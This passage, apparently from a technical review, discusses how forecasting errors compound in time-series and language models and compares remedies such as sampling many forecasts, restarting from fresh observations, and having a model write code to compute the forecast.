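Several newer methods use more computation to choose among forecasts. *Diversified Scaling Inference in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) draws up to 128 forecasts from Chronos and compares ways of combining them. It also considers sampling from slightly altered histories, which could average out mistakes that depend on accidental details of the input. *Think Before You Forecast* (2026) generates varied candidates with a frozen forecaster, then synthesises them into one forecast. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) predicts the mean, the median and the greedy answer from the language model's internal activations to try to avoid sampling, and checks these predictions against 100 samples per series.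 This could save computation, but even an accurate estimate of the model's mean would reproduce any error in that mean.

When the governing equation is known, a user can keep the run that does best on Rushdi's step-consistency check instead of averaging the runs. No such check exists for ordinary demand or sales data, because they have no known governing equation.

### Restarting from fresh observations

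When the actual values arrive, the forecaster replaces its predictions with them, which removes the accumulated error in a way that no estimate of the error can. In the earlier example with A = 1.05 and a fresh error of 0.01 per hour, the error reaches 21 after 96 hours. If the forecaster restarts from actual values every 24 hours, the error never exceeds 0.45.

Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of true and self-generated inputs also measures how much this remedy helps, because giving TimeMixer the true values before each block amounts to restarting it every 96 hours. Where feeding back its own predictions raised the error by 28.8%, restarting would lower it by about 22%. The closest example for a language model is Serval's counter, which returned to the correct value within two steps once the true count came before every message.

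Restarting the forecast from new readings helps only if the decision can wait for them. A grid operator who revises tomorrow's schedule every evening can use each day's readings, but one who has to buy fuel a month ahead needs the full 720-hour forecast before those readings arrive.

### Letting a program do the calculation

A language model can also write a program that computes the forecast, so that it doesn't have to carry each number forward itself. This may help if weak arithmetic and difficulty with repeated operations limit language models as forecasters, as Gruver and colleagues suggest they might. They also note that many series don't need precise arithmetic, and they did not test code as a remedy.

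Computing the forecast with a program removes mistakes in carrying out a rule. The program also keeps about 16 significant digits, where a text forecast might keep three. In the logistic map, the extra digits delay the effect of rounding by about 43 steps. A past total or a wrong digit in the model's context no longer affects the calculation.

The program still computes each value from earlier ones, so an error in its rule can compound. If the model writes the logistic map with a factor of 3.99 instead of 4 and starts from 0.4, the error passes 0.1 at the sixth step. The difficult part is then finding the right rule. Gruver and colleagues showed GPT-4 the code for several functions and asked which one had produced a series. GPT-4 did much better than chance after reasoning in text, but it was better at continuing the numbers directly. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this test is weak evidence about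 current models.

ARIMA's clear lead over GPT-3.5 in Cao and Wang's tests gives some idea of the possible benefit, although the researchers, rather than the language model, chose the method. A model that writes code could choose a method itself by hiding the last part of the history, running several candidate programs and keeping the one that forecasts the hidden values best. This would test each program's full rollout against real data before the model commits to a forecast.
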